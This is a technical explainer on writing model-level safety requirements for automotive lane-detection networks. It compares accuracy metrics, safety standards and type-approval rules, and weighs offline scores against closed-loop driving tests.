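# Model-level safety requirements for lane-detection networks: accuracy, robustness and reproducibility

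## What a lane-detection network does and what is required of it

A lane-detection network is a neural network that takes a camera image of the road and returns the positions of the lane markings. Car makers use such networks in automated lane centring, which steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. If the network places the left marking half a metre too far to the left, the computed lane centre moves a quarter of a metre to the left, and the car follows it.

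Safety requirements state in advance how accurate the network must be, under which conditions, and how engineers will check this. They are harder to write than requirements for ordinary software because the network learns to distinguish a marking from a crack in the asphalt from examples, rather than following a rule written by a programmer. Training sets millions of weights using images labelled by people, and those weights determine how the network makes the distinction.

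### From the camera to the steering

A camera behind the windscreen takes perhaps 30 images a second. At 120 km/h, the car travels 1.1 metres between images. A processor crops and rescales each image and passes it to the network, which returns the positions of the lane markings in the image. Software then uses the camera's height and angle to convert these pixel positions into positions on the road in metres.

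The lane tracker then combines the new positions with those from earlier images and with the car's measured motion. This smooths out jitter and bridges short gaps where paint has worn away or a lorry hides it. The controller uses the tracked markings to compute the lateral deviation, which is the sideways distance in metres between the car and the lane centre, and sends a steering command to reduce it. The steering motor turns the wheels, so each detection affects where the car is when the next image is taken.

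Because of the tracker, a marking missed in one image out of thirty may have no effect. But if the network follows a tar seam for ten images in a row, a third of a second, the car travels 11 metres on wrong information. A count of wrong images does not show whether the errors were isolated or consecutive.

Lane-detection networks output markings in several forms. Some produce a pixel mask, which labels every pixel as marking or background, and later software fits a line through the marking pixels. Row-wise networks divide the image into horizontal rows and pick the column where the marking lies in each row. Anchor-based networks start from a fixed set of candidate lines and return, for each line, a confidence score and the sideways offsets that shift it onto a real marking. Others return only the coefficients of a curve, such as the four of a cubic polynomial. A requirement written in mask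 pixels means little for a network that returns coefficients, so requirements are better written in metres on the road, which allows all four forms to be compared.

### Counting correct and wrong detections

Suppose human labellers have drawn 40 markings in ten test images, and the network reports 38. Of those 38, 36 lie close enough to a labelled marking to count as matches, or true positives. The other two, perhaps a kerb edge and a tar seam, are false positives. The four labelled markings without a match are false negatives. A true negative would be a place without a marking where the network reports none. There is no natural way to count true negatives except in pixel masks, and the usual scores do not use them.

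Precision is the share of detections that are real markings, here 36/38, or 94.7%. Recall is the share of real markings that the network detects, here 36/40, or 90%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 92.3%. All three depend on the distance chosen as the limit for "close enough".

A detection can also score well despite a dangerous error. *LSM* (2024), a paper that proposes a safety metric for lane detection, describes a case in which one lane boundary is detected correctly over the full 30 metres ahead of the car and the other over only 20. The last 10 metres of the second boundary are displaced far enough to take the car out of its lane. Precision is still about 83% and recall about 100%, which gives an F1 of roughly 91%.

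### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds for which the maker designs the function. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system is Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, so the driver may look away but must take over on request. Most lane centring on sale is Level 2, which requires the driver to supervise all the time.

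The ODD determines which images belong in the test. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) gives a lane-keeping example whose ODD is a dry highway in daylight, without rain or snow, at no more than 120 km/h. A network for that function need not find markings on a wet road at night, but the car must then detect when it is raining. In the example, road tests show that the highway pilot does not detect rain and still lets the driver switch it on. Each ODD limit that the network relies on therefore needs its own requirement for the part of the car that detects when the limit has been reached.

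### System, component and model requirements

Engineers write requirements at three levels. System requirements state what the car must do, component requirements state what the lane-detection part must deliver, and model requirements state what the trained network must score in tests. The requirements for one hazard, a car drifting out of its lane because of a misplaced marking, might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

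| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | While active within its ODD, the function shall keep all wheels inside the lane markings. |
| Component | The lane-detection component shall report both markings of the car's own lane, up to 40 m ahead, with a sideways error of at most 0.20 m, or report within 0.3 s that it cannot. |
| Model | On test images sampled from the ODD, the network shall place both markings within 0.15 m of their labelled positions in at least 99.5% of images, at 95% confidence. |

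The model gets 0.15 m and not 0.20 m because the camera's calibration and the conversion to metres use up the rest.

How strict the lower-level requirements must be depends on the car's design. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors that missed a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If the car brakes whenever at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, and if the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability of a miss falls to about 1 in 90,000. The independence assumption is the weak point, as an example from Radlak and colleagues shows. It has two lane-detection networks with separate cameras and a vote between them, but the safety analysis finds that the networks have similar architectures and the same training data, so they will tend to fail on the same images. A developer who wants a looser model requirement because there is a second network should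 first have to show that the two networks' errors do not coincide.

Meaning also gets lost when a system requirement is turned into requirements for the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, calls the difference between what people intend and what the explicit requirement covers the "semantic gap". In its worked example, "identify the pedestrian" becomes a rule that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) points out that AMLAS gives no detailed guidance on how to write such rules or trace them back to the system requirement. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety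 Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) addresses this gap for an automotive perception component.

### Why "shall detect visible lane markings" cannot be verified

A first draft of the model requirement often reads "the network shall detect visible lane markings", but no test can show that a trained network meets this requirement.

"Visible" has no fixed meaning, so one labeller will draw a half-worn white line on pale concrete and another will leave it out. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Road paint is easier to define than the contents of a web page, since road authorities prescribe its width and colour, but ghost lines left over from roadworks are still ambiguous. "Detect" has no stated tolerance, so a marking found 40 cm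 from its true position may or may not count.

The sentence's worst problem is that it gives no failure rate, which better definitions would not fix. It covers every image the camera could ever take, so no number of successes can prove that it is met, and one miss is enough to violate it. Werling and colleagues show the same problem with a much more exact requirement, to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres with a longitudinal error of at most 1 metre. No current perception system can meet that with certainty, and intensive testing will always find violations. In their calculation, even a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters has an estimated failure probability of 1/1002. With conventional code, an engineer can at least read the branches and reason about all inputs of a given kind, which isn't possible with a list of weights.

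Engineers can test a statistical statement about a defined population of images, with a tolerance, a rate and a confidence level, as in the last row of the table. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes checking, before development starts, whether a requirement needs machine learning at all. Where part of the requirement can be specified completely, ordinary code should implement that part instead of the network. For lane centring, that code could reject any pair of markings less than 2.5 or more than 4.5 metres apart.

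One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) warned that when something in a machine-learning system is slightly off, the whole system may degrade completely rather than slightly. If that is right, a small margin on one model requirement offers less protection than it appears to.

### Five indicators for the model

Radlak and colleagues, who work largely at the safety consultancy exida, set out to fit machine learning into ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard. The standard requires developers to produce many documents and records, called work products. For each work product that machine learning affects, the paper describes what to add and gives a lane-detection example.

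The model requirements go into the software safety requirements specification, where the paper lists the performance indicators to cover: average precision (a single score combining precision and recall), reproducibility of results, and robustness to noise, data augmentation and adversarial attacks. Data augmentation means making new images by altering existing ones. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image or scene intended to make the network fail. Reproducibility means that repeated training gives equally good networks, which the paper's example checks on ten independently trained networks.

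The paper presents the list only as a starting point. The list contains no thresholds, and pass/fail criteria are outside the paper's scope. The paper predicts that this work product will be among the most challenging, and the approach had not been validated on a real development project. The paper's lane example sets a limit on lane position deviation, a measure of how far the detected lane lies from the true one, rather than on average precision. Still, a developer who can specify a number, a test set and a procedure for each of the five items has most of a model-level specification.

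### What the standards require and what they leave open

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Developers rate each hazard by severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability by the driver (C1 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which the sum of the three class numbers determines the safety integrity level (ASIL). A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower sums give "quality management" (QM), which carries no ASIL.

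For lane keeping, Werling and colleagues note that a violent swerve calls for ASIL D, but a simple limit on steering force deals with it without any help from perception. The driver can probably correct a gentle drift, so at Level 2 it is usually rated QM. ISO 26262 may therefore not cover the failure that a lane-detection network is most likely to cause. The standard also assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and expects developers to fix every error they find, which nobody can do for a perception network.

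ISO 21448 (2022) applies to the drift because it covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough, for instance when low sun washes out the lane paint. Developers must look for such conditions, set a criterion for acceptable risk and produce evidence that they meet it. Werling and colleagues give one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours as an example of a Level 2 target that road tests can demonstrate. Abbaspour and colleagues, at Qualcomm, warn that a QM rating, which means ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL, does not exempt a hazard from assessment. In a hands-off Level 2 function, they found a hazard of severity class S2 and controllability class C2 that ISO 26262 rated QM but ISO 21448 requires developers to assess.

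ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both standards to artificial intelligence. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification. It calls for safety requirements on the AI system, data controls, verification, monitoring in operation, and a project-specific assurance argument. According to its introduction, detailed product requirements are not possible because of the range of applications and the pace of change. The specification also does not cover hazard analysis.

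Werling and colleagues object that this leaves a gap between the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and the targets for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the vehicle-level risk has already been broken down into target metrics and error rates for the component. ISO 21448 recommends that breakdown for Level 3 and above but is vague about the method, so the assumption fails for those systems. The objection is strong, because the ISO/PAS 8800 subclause on metrics and threshold design helps only once a component target exists. A Level 2 developer is better off because road tests can check the whole car against its target, but those tests do not yield a pass mark for the network. In both cases the developer has to derive the network's targets.

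UL 4600, first released in April 2020, instead lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that UL 4600 explicitly names adversarial vulnerability and non-determinism. It prescribes no technology and, as Radlak and colleagues observe, no pass/fail criteria. None of the four documents sets a numerical requirement for lane-detection networks.

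### Type approval and the judgement of an assessor

UN vehicle regulations do not supply that number either. Which regulation applies depends on the driver's role. Regulation 171 (text on EUR-Lex) sets minimum safety requirements for Level 2 driver control assistance. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the system performs the driving task instead of the driver. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. According to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch approval authority RDW, the original limit was 60 km/h in a single lane, and the later one was 130 km/h with lane changes. The regulation is still changing. In September 2026, a UN working party supported aligning Regulation 157's safety management rules with those of Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

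The UN's vehicle forum voted for a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, but as of early December 2026 it is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. It does not cover assisted driving, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One of its drafters told the forum that it relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

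The term "certification" is therefore used loosely for lane-detection networks. It can mean type approval, in which a national authority approves a type of vehicle, or one of its systems, against a UN regulation. The authority examines the network as part of that vehicle or system and does not certify it separately. "Certification" can also mean that an independent assessor has read the safety case and judged that the evidence supports the claim. The assessor has no official pass mark for the network and will ask where the developer's thresholds came from.

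## Choosing the accuracy metric

An assessor will want to know why the developer chose a metric, as well as where its threshold came from. Most published results for lane-detection networks give accuracy or F1, calculated in image pixels. Researchers introduced these scores to rank networks on a shared set of images, and a high rank does not by itself mean that a car will stay in its lane.

Pixel tolerances can be related to distances on the road through the camera's geometry. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is mounted 1.3 metres above a flat road (illustrative values), a sideways shift of one metre at a distance of Z metres covers 1,000/Z pixels, and the road surface at that distance appears 1,300/Z rows below the horizon. Distant road therefore takes up very little of the image.

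### Accuracy on TuSimple

The TuSimple benchmark, from a 2017 competition, contains 6,408 labelled images of American roads. The evaluation compares predicted and labelled markings at fixed image rows. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the labelled one:

accuracy = correct points / labelled points

A line counts as a true positive if at least 85% of its points are correct. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) still describes this accuracy measure and F1 as the two most widely used metrics for lane detection.

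For the camera above, 20 pixels corresponds to 0.2 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 1 metre at 50. The 85% rule allows further error at long range. A marking labelled from 5 to 50 metres ahead occupies 234 rows, and the lowest 85% of those rows reach only 21 metres ahead. A predicted line could follow the marking that far, then veer onto the verge, and still count as a true positive.

Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020) measured how permissive the accuracy metric is in *PolyLaneNet*. They fitted curves directly to the labels of the test images, which gives the best score any network restricted to such curves could reach. Straight lines reached 96.22% and fifth-degree polynomials 98.03%. The best network in their comparison scored 96.87%, so a method that can only draw straight lines could have come within one percentage point of it.

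Accuracy also stays the same when a network detects a marking that isn't there, because the formula counts only labelled points. The formula gives every marking equal weight, too. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, point out that missing the far marking of the neighbouring lane lowers accuracy as much as missing the left marking of the car's own lane. In the second case, the software may mistake the neighbouring lane's marking for the car's own and steer the car to the left.

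### F1 on CULane

CULane is a larger dataset of about 133,000 images from urban driving, 34,680 of them for testing. *SAMIRO* (2025) and Zou, in *A Comparative Study of Multi-Model Lane Detection Methods*, describe its evaluation procedure. The evaluation program draws each predicted and each labelled marking as a band 30 pixels wide. For every pair, it calculates the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two bands share divided by the total area they cover. It then matches predictions with labels one to one and counts a match as a true positive if its IoU is above 0.5. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated from the resulting counts.

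Two parallel bands of width w whose centre lines are a distance d apart have an overlap of (w − d)/(w + d). With 30-pixel bands, a prediction passes a threshold of 0.5 if it is less than 10 pixels off, and a threshold of 0.75 if it is less than 4.3 pixels off. These distances are measured at right angles to the marking, so if a marking crosses the image at 30 degrees to the horizontal, the prediction can be 20 pixels off sideways before it reaches the 0.5 limit.

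Overlap penalises a wrong far end even less than TuSimple's rule does. If a predicted line lies exactly on the marking over a share a of its length in the image and misses it completely over the rest, the overlap is a/(2 − a), which exceeds 0.5 when a is more than two thirds. For the marking that runs from 5 to 50 metres ahead of the car, the nearest two thirds of that length end at 12.5 metres.

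The highest CULane score up to May 2026 appears to be the F1 of 81.46% at an overlap of 0.5 in *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). *DiffusionLane* (2025) had reached 81.32% the year before. On LLAMAS, a dataset of American roads, *DiffusionLane* scored 97.59%, which leaves little room to tell good networks apart. At an overlap of 0.75, the *GFSR* network's CULane score drops to 65.01%. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of predicted and labelled lines, so if both scores come from the same detections, about a fifth of the lines that match at 0.5 are placed too loosely to match at 0.75.

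The stricter overlap threshold can also reveal improvements that barely show at the usual one. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) reports a change to the existing LaneATT network that raised F1 by 0.17 points at a threshold of 0.5 and by 1.01 points at 0.75.

F1 does not show which kind of mistake a network makes. In Zou's tests on night images, two older networks, SCNN and PINet, had almost the same F1 (0.656 and 0.661). SCNN had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.65. PINet had a precision of 0.83 but a recall of only 0.55, so it reported fewer false markings but missed nearly half of the real ones. A car with PINet would often have to report that it cannot find the lane, whereas a car with SCNN would more often follow something that is not a marking, and these hazards call for different safeguards.

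### Average precision

Lane-detection networks usually attach a confidence score to each detection, and later software discards detections below a chosen threshold. F1 describes the result at one threshold. Average precision (AP) covers all of them. The evaluation program ranks the detections by confidence and works down the list, recalculating precision and recall at each step. Suppose the images contain four real lanes and the network returns five detections:

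| Rank | Confidence | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | 0.70 | wrong | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | right | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | wrong | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP is the sum of each rise in recall times the precision at that rank. Recall rises by 0.25 at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so AP = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.69. The fourth lane, which the network never finds, adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes or matching thresholds. Evaluation programs differ in how they smooth the precision–recall curve, so a requirement that uses AP has to specify the variant.

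The car, however, runs at a single threshold. At 0.8, the network in the table has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. At 0.65, precision falls to 67% and recall stays at 50%, and at 0.5 both are 75%. The network's AP is 0.69 whichever threshold the car uses. AP also depends only on the order of the confidences. If a new training run halved every confidence, AP would still be 0.69, but a car with its threshold at 0.5 would receive no detections. A requirement based on AP must therefore also include precision and recall at the operating threshold, and the developer has to fix that threshold before the final test.

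Confidence is also a weak guide to how accurately the network has placed a marking. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between the two in existing anchor-based networks, because the confidence score is trained to predict whether a marking exists, not whether its position is right. When they also trained the network to estimate the quality of the position and combined the two scores, the correlation rose to 0.69. A lane tracker that gives more weight to confident detections will sometimes favor the less accurately placed line.

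### Average precision for curves in metres

AP needs a rule for when a detection is correct. Object detectors use the overlap between boxes, which works badly for thin lines. A better rule comes from networks that build a map online (while the car drives). *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how these networks take images from cameras all round the car and return lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lists of points on the ground, viewed from above.

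The evaluation compares a predicted curve with a labelled one by their Chamfer distance. To calculate this, it averages the distance from each point on the first curve to the nearest point on the second, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages, for instance by taking their mean. The prediction counts as correct if the Chamfer distance is below a threshold. For each class of map element, the evaluation computes average precision (AP) at several thresholds, for example 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, and averages the results.

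This improves on measuring in pixels, because an error of half a metre counts the same at every distance. But the thresholds suit a map better than a steering task. A predicted divider that lies 0.4 metres to one side of the true one along its whole length passes all three thresholds, so a network with that error everywhere could have an AP of 100%. The averaging also hides local errors. If a predicted 30-metre divider is exact for 25 metres and 2 metres off for the last 5, its Chamfer distance is only about 0.33 metres.

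Lou and colleagues also measured what the car's planner did with the maps. When they disturbed the cameras with a flashlight to make the network predict a turn too early, mAP fell only from 47.1% to 44.4%, but the share of scenes in which the planner drew a path across the real road boundary rose from 10% to 27%. A less carefully aimed disturbance lowered the AP for road boundaries slightly more but raised the share of unsafe paths only to 21%. For lane centring, a developer could keep the method, shrink the thresholds and restrict the score to the two markings of the car's own lane.

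### Lane position deviation

Lane position deviation, which Radlak and colleagues limit in their example, comes from a 2014 paper by Satzoda and Trivedi. Tabelini and colleagues describe it as the error between the prediction and the truth for the car's own lane, covering both near and far parts of the view. In its simplest form it is an average of sideways gaps:

lane position deviation = (1/n) × Σ |predicted position − true position|

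where the sum runs over n points on the two markings.

In the curve-fitting experiment, straight lines had a deviation of 1.512 and fifth-degree curves 0.382, a fourfold difference, although their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. Deviation differed less between trained networks. It was 2.532 for a network restricted to straight lines and 2.314 for one that predicted cubic curves, while their accuracy was almost identical, at 88.63% and 88.62%.

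The formula has three gaps that a requirement must close. An image in which the network finds nothing contributes no deviation, so a network that misses difficult markings can have a better average. Like the Chamfer distance, an average over the whole length can hide a large error on a short stretch. Absolute values also discard the direction of the error. The deviation is 0.3 metres whether the network places both markings 0.3 metres too far outward or both 0.3 metres too far to the left. The outward error leaves the computed lane centre in place, but the leftward error moves it by 0.3 metres, and the car follows it. Recording signed errors and calculating the error of the lane centre, which is the mean of the two signed errors, closes this last gap.

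### The Lane Safety Metric

*LSM* proposes the Lane Safety Metric, which uses the lane centre together with the car's speed and surroundings. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a detection with only one marking scores 0.

The first component is range. The shorter of the two detected markings must extend at least as far as the car needs for an emergency stop, plus 10%:

required range = 1.1 × (v × t + v²/2a)

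Here v is the speed, t the processing delay and a the braking deceleration. At 100 km/h and 7.5 m/s², the requirement is about 57 metres before any delay. If the detected range is shorter, the score depends on the speed the car would still have at the end of that range, √(v² − 2a × range). An impact with another vehicle at less than 8.3 m/s scores between 0.6 and 0.8, and one above 16.7 m/s scores 0. In one of the paper's examples, a car at 100 km/h detects its right lane marking over 60 metres but its left over only 30. The car would still be travelling at 17.9 m/s at the end of the detected lane, so the score is 0, although precision is about 100% and recall about 75%.

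The second component is the sideways error of the lane centre. The available margin is half the difference between lane width and vehicle width, or 0.8 metres for a 1.9-metre car in a 3.5-metre lane. The score falls linearly from 1.0 at no error to 0.8 when the error reaches 80% of the margin, here 0.64 metres. Beyond that point, the score depends on what lies next to the lane, such as oncoming traffic or a pavement, and on the speed of a possible collision. An error counts only if it persists over the distance the car travels during the processing delay, so a single stray point has no effect. The overall score is the lower of the range score and the sideways score.

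The paper tests two pretrained networks, UFLD and LaneATT, on ten simulated drives of ten seconds each, with a tolerance of 0.10 metres for precision and recall. Three of the results have nearly the same F1:

| Network and drive | F1 | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| UFLD, first motorway drive | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| LaneATT, second rural drive | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LaneATT, third rural drive | 0.56 | 0.13 |

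On the motorway, UFLD's detections were off by about 0.3 metres, which exceeds the 0.10-metre tolerance but is harmless in a wide lane. In the third rural drive, LaneATT found 77% of the labelled marking points, but its mean safety score was only 0.13.

This is good evidence that no single F1 value can serve as a safety threshold, but weaker evidence for the safety score itself. The detections did not steer the simulated car, so the score remains a calculation of what might happen, and these tests do not show that a car with a score of 0.9 leaves its lane less often than one with 0.7. Averages can also hide poor results, since UFLD's 0.93 includes an image with a score of 0.51. *EPSM* (2025), a later metric for perception as a whole, adapts the lane score by averaging the sideways error over all points, which makes it less sensitive to a short departure. If the lane centre is exact for 25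 metres and 1.5 metres off for the next 5, the average error is 0.25 metres, which passes. The original rule would count those 5 metres as a failure for a car at 100 km/h with a delay of 0.1 seconds, because the car covers only 2.8 metres in that time.

### Measuring how far the car leaves the lane centre

Sato and Chen measured what happens when the detections do steer. Their end-to-end lateral deviation is the largest distance between the car and the lane centre during a short simulated drive:

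E2E-LD = max |L(t) − C(t)| for t up to T

L(t) is the car's sideways position, C(t) is the sideways position of the lane centre, and T is one second, or 20 images. At each step, the network detects the lane markings, and a controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, calculates a steering angle. A simple model of the car's motion then gives the new position, and the software warps the recorded image to show the view from there.

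This is too slow to run throughout training, so they also defined a surrogate, the per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD). The network processes only the current image, which produces the first steering command. The simulated car then follows the true lane centre for a set number of steps, and the PSLD is the car's largest deviation divided by the number of steps. Because of this division, the PSLD ranks detections but is not a distance that an engineer can compare with the room in the lane.

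The study covers four networks, one for each main type of output, all trained on TuSimple images. Sato and Chen labelled 100 one-second scenes (2,000 images) from recordings of a car travelling at more than 48 km/h. They ran each scene once without an attack and once with a simulated patch on the road, measuring 3.6 by 36 metres and starting 7 metres ahead of the car. The patch patterns came from a method they had published with others in 2021. For this study, they chose patterns to shift the probability-weighted average position of all detected lines to the left in 50 scenes and to the right in the other 50. In the table, r is the correlation with end-to-end deviation across the 100 scenes, and the surrogate runs for ten steps.

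| | SCNN | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet | LaneATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: deviation (m) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Normal: accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Normal: F1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Normal: r of accuracy | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.57 |
| Normal: r of F1 | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| Normal: r of surrogate | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Attack: deviation (m) | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
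| Attack: accuracy | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Attack: r of accuracy | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0.08 |
| Attack: r of surrogate | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In normal driving, accuracy and F1 correlate negatively with deviation, with every correlation at −0.55 or below. Deviation is an error in metres, so lower is better, while higher is better for accuracy and F1. A negative correlation therefore means that scenes with higher accuracy had smaller deviations, as they should if the metric is useful. The surrogate's correlations are positive because it is also an error. The negative correlations do not support Sato and Chen's warning that work on the conventional metrics may have made driving worse.

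On this reading, the average size of the correlation for normal driving is 0.60 for accuracy, 0.58 for F1 and 0.59 for the surrogate, so the pixel metrics did as well as the one built for driving. The same problem affects the search for better settings. Sato and Chen tried tolerances from 5 to 50 pixels and line thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, and for normal driving their results list 5 pixels and 0.9 as the best pair. With those settings, F1 drops to between 0.01 and 0.10 and hardly correlates with deviation, so they are a poor choice.

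Two other findings support a driving-based metric. First, under attack, accuracy and F1 were poor indicators of which scenes went badly, while the surrogate's correlation was at least 0.93. Second, accuracy was a poor way to compare networks. PolyLaneNet's accuracy was 15 points below SCNN's in normal driving, yet both kept the car equally close to the lane centre. Under attack, PolyLaneNet had the second-lowest accuracy but the smallest deviation. Accuracy was also misleading in an earlier check on 30 TuSimple clips. SCNN had the highest accuracy of the four networks under attack, 58%, even where the patch had badly distorted its detected lines.

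But the comparison covers only four networks, and its results partly changed when Sato and Chen trained all four further on 100 other scenes from the same source as the test scenes. PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose to 0.93, level with the others, its deviation in normal driving fell to 0.13 metres, the lowest of the four, and it now had the highest F1. Under attack, SCNN had the smallest deviation, at 0.52 metres against PolyLaneNet's 0.54. Part of the original disagreement between accuracy and deviation therefore probably came from testing the networks on unfamiliar images.

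They also tried the average distance between detected and true markings seen from above. Its correlation with deviation averaged 0.41 in normal driving, weaker than for the surrogate or plain accuracy, and 0.29 under attack. They explain that distant points dominate the average because they have the largest errors, even though they influence steering the least. Lane position deviation therefore needs separate limits for the near and far parts of the lane, because converting it to metres is not enough.

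The simulation is also short, at one second. If a network places the lane centre 0.3 metres too far left in every image, the car will move there gradually, and much of that movement may come after the simulation ends. A developer who adopts end-to-end deviation should run the simulation long enough for the car to settle, and should include the lane tracker, which the study left out.

### Whether offline scores predict driving

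All of these metrics except end-to-end deviation are offline scores. The network processes recorded images, so its errors do not affect the images it receives next, as they would in a closed-loop test. Recent work on how offline scores relate to closed-loop results concerns planners, which take in sensor data and return a path for the car to drive, so it applies to lane detection only indirectly.

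Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared offline errors with closed-loop driving scores for 82 driving models in the CARLA simulator. Two error measures recommended in earlier work had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, 0.08 higher than any earlier metric. The 82 models are variants of one design, and the researchers degraded some by switching off random parts of the network, so the figures may not hold for well-trained competing models.

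*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) collects published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM, an offline benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. NAVSIM simulates four seconds of the planned path against recorded traffic and combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress into one score. For the eight planners with complete data, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score for seven planners. Larger distances tended to go with lower scores, as expected, but the correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

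With eight planners, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third offline but only fifth in the closed loop, because the benchmark penalises slow driving. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 and collision avoidance only 0.45. *iPad* (2025), a paper on a planner of that name, also gives contrary evidence for part of such scores. It compares 20 checkpoints saved while training its network and finds that better offline collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving, which it attributes to recorded traffic not reacting to the car.

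Much of this does not transfer to lane centring, which has no route to complete and gets no credit for making progress through traffic. Errors do build up in the same way, though, because each one changes the next image. In both the NAVSIM comparison with plain distance and Sato and Chen's results under attack, a score that simulates the car's motion did better than one that measures geometry alone. A short simulation is therefore worth running, at least for difficult scenes. However, a rank correlation of 0.90 for planners is no evidence that a given score for a lane-detection network is high enough, because it concerns only the order of the candidates and a safety requirement needs an absolute level.

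### Which metrics to combine

Each metric has a use somewhere in development, though few belong in the requirement itself.

| Metric | What speaks for it | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|
| TuSimple accuracy, CULane F1 | Public images and many published scores | Shortlisting network designs, with F1 at an overlap of 0.75 |
| Average precision | Does not depend on the choice of threshold | Comparing training runs and choosing the operating threshold |
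| Precision and recall at the operating threshold | Describe the detections that the car receives | Model requirement |
| Signed sideways error in metres, by distance | Follows directly from the component's tolerance | Main model requirement |
| Lane Safety Metric | Takes in speed, range and surroundings | Finding dangerous scenes for engineers to review |
| Per-frame simulated deviation | Needs one image and the true lane centre | Checking each new version, especially on difficult scenes |
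| End-to-end lateral deviation | Includes the controller and the build-up of errors | Closed-loop test of release candidates |

The main requirement should limit the sideways error of both markings of the car's own lane, in metres, with separate limits for near and far road. The result should be the share of images in which both markings are within these limits, and an image with a missing marking must count as a failure. Suppose that in 1,000 test images the network misses a marking in four and places a marking outside the limits in another four. The pass rate is 99.2%, which fails a 99.5% requirement even before any allowance for statistical confidence. If the developer leaves out the four images with a missing marking, the rate rises to 99.6% and the same network passes.

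The specification should also include precision and recall at the operating threshold, with a matching distance in metres, because falsely detected and missed markings lead to different hazards. The test images should include continuous sequences so that the developer can also limit how many consecutive images may fail. Average precision, the first indicator on Radlak and colleagues' list, can stay in the specification as a reported figure without being the pass criterion.

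The closed-loop test then checks whether these limits are right. If a network meets them and the simulated car still drifts, the likely causes are errors that are all in the same direction or a controller that reacts badly to small jumps in the network's output. The developer should then tighten the limits or add one for the error in the lane centre. If the network fails the limits but the car stays centred, the developer should check which images failed, and should loosen the limits only after testing the same errors on bends and in narrow lanes.

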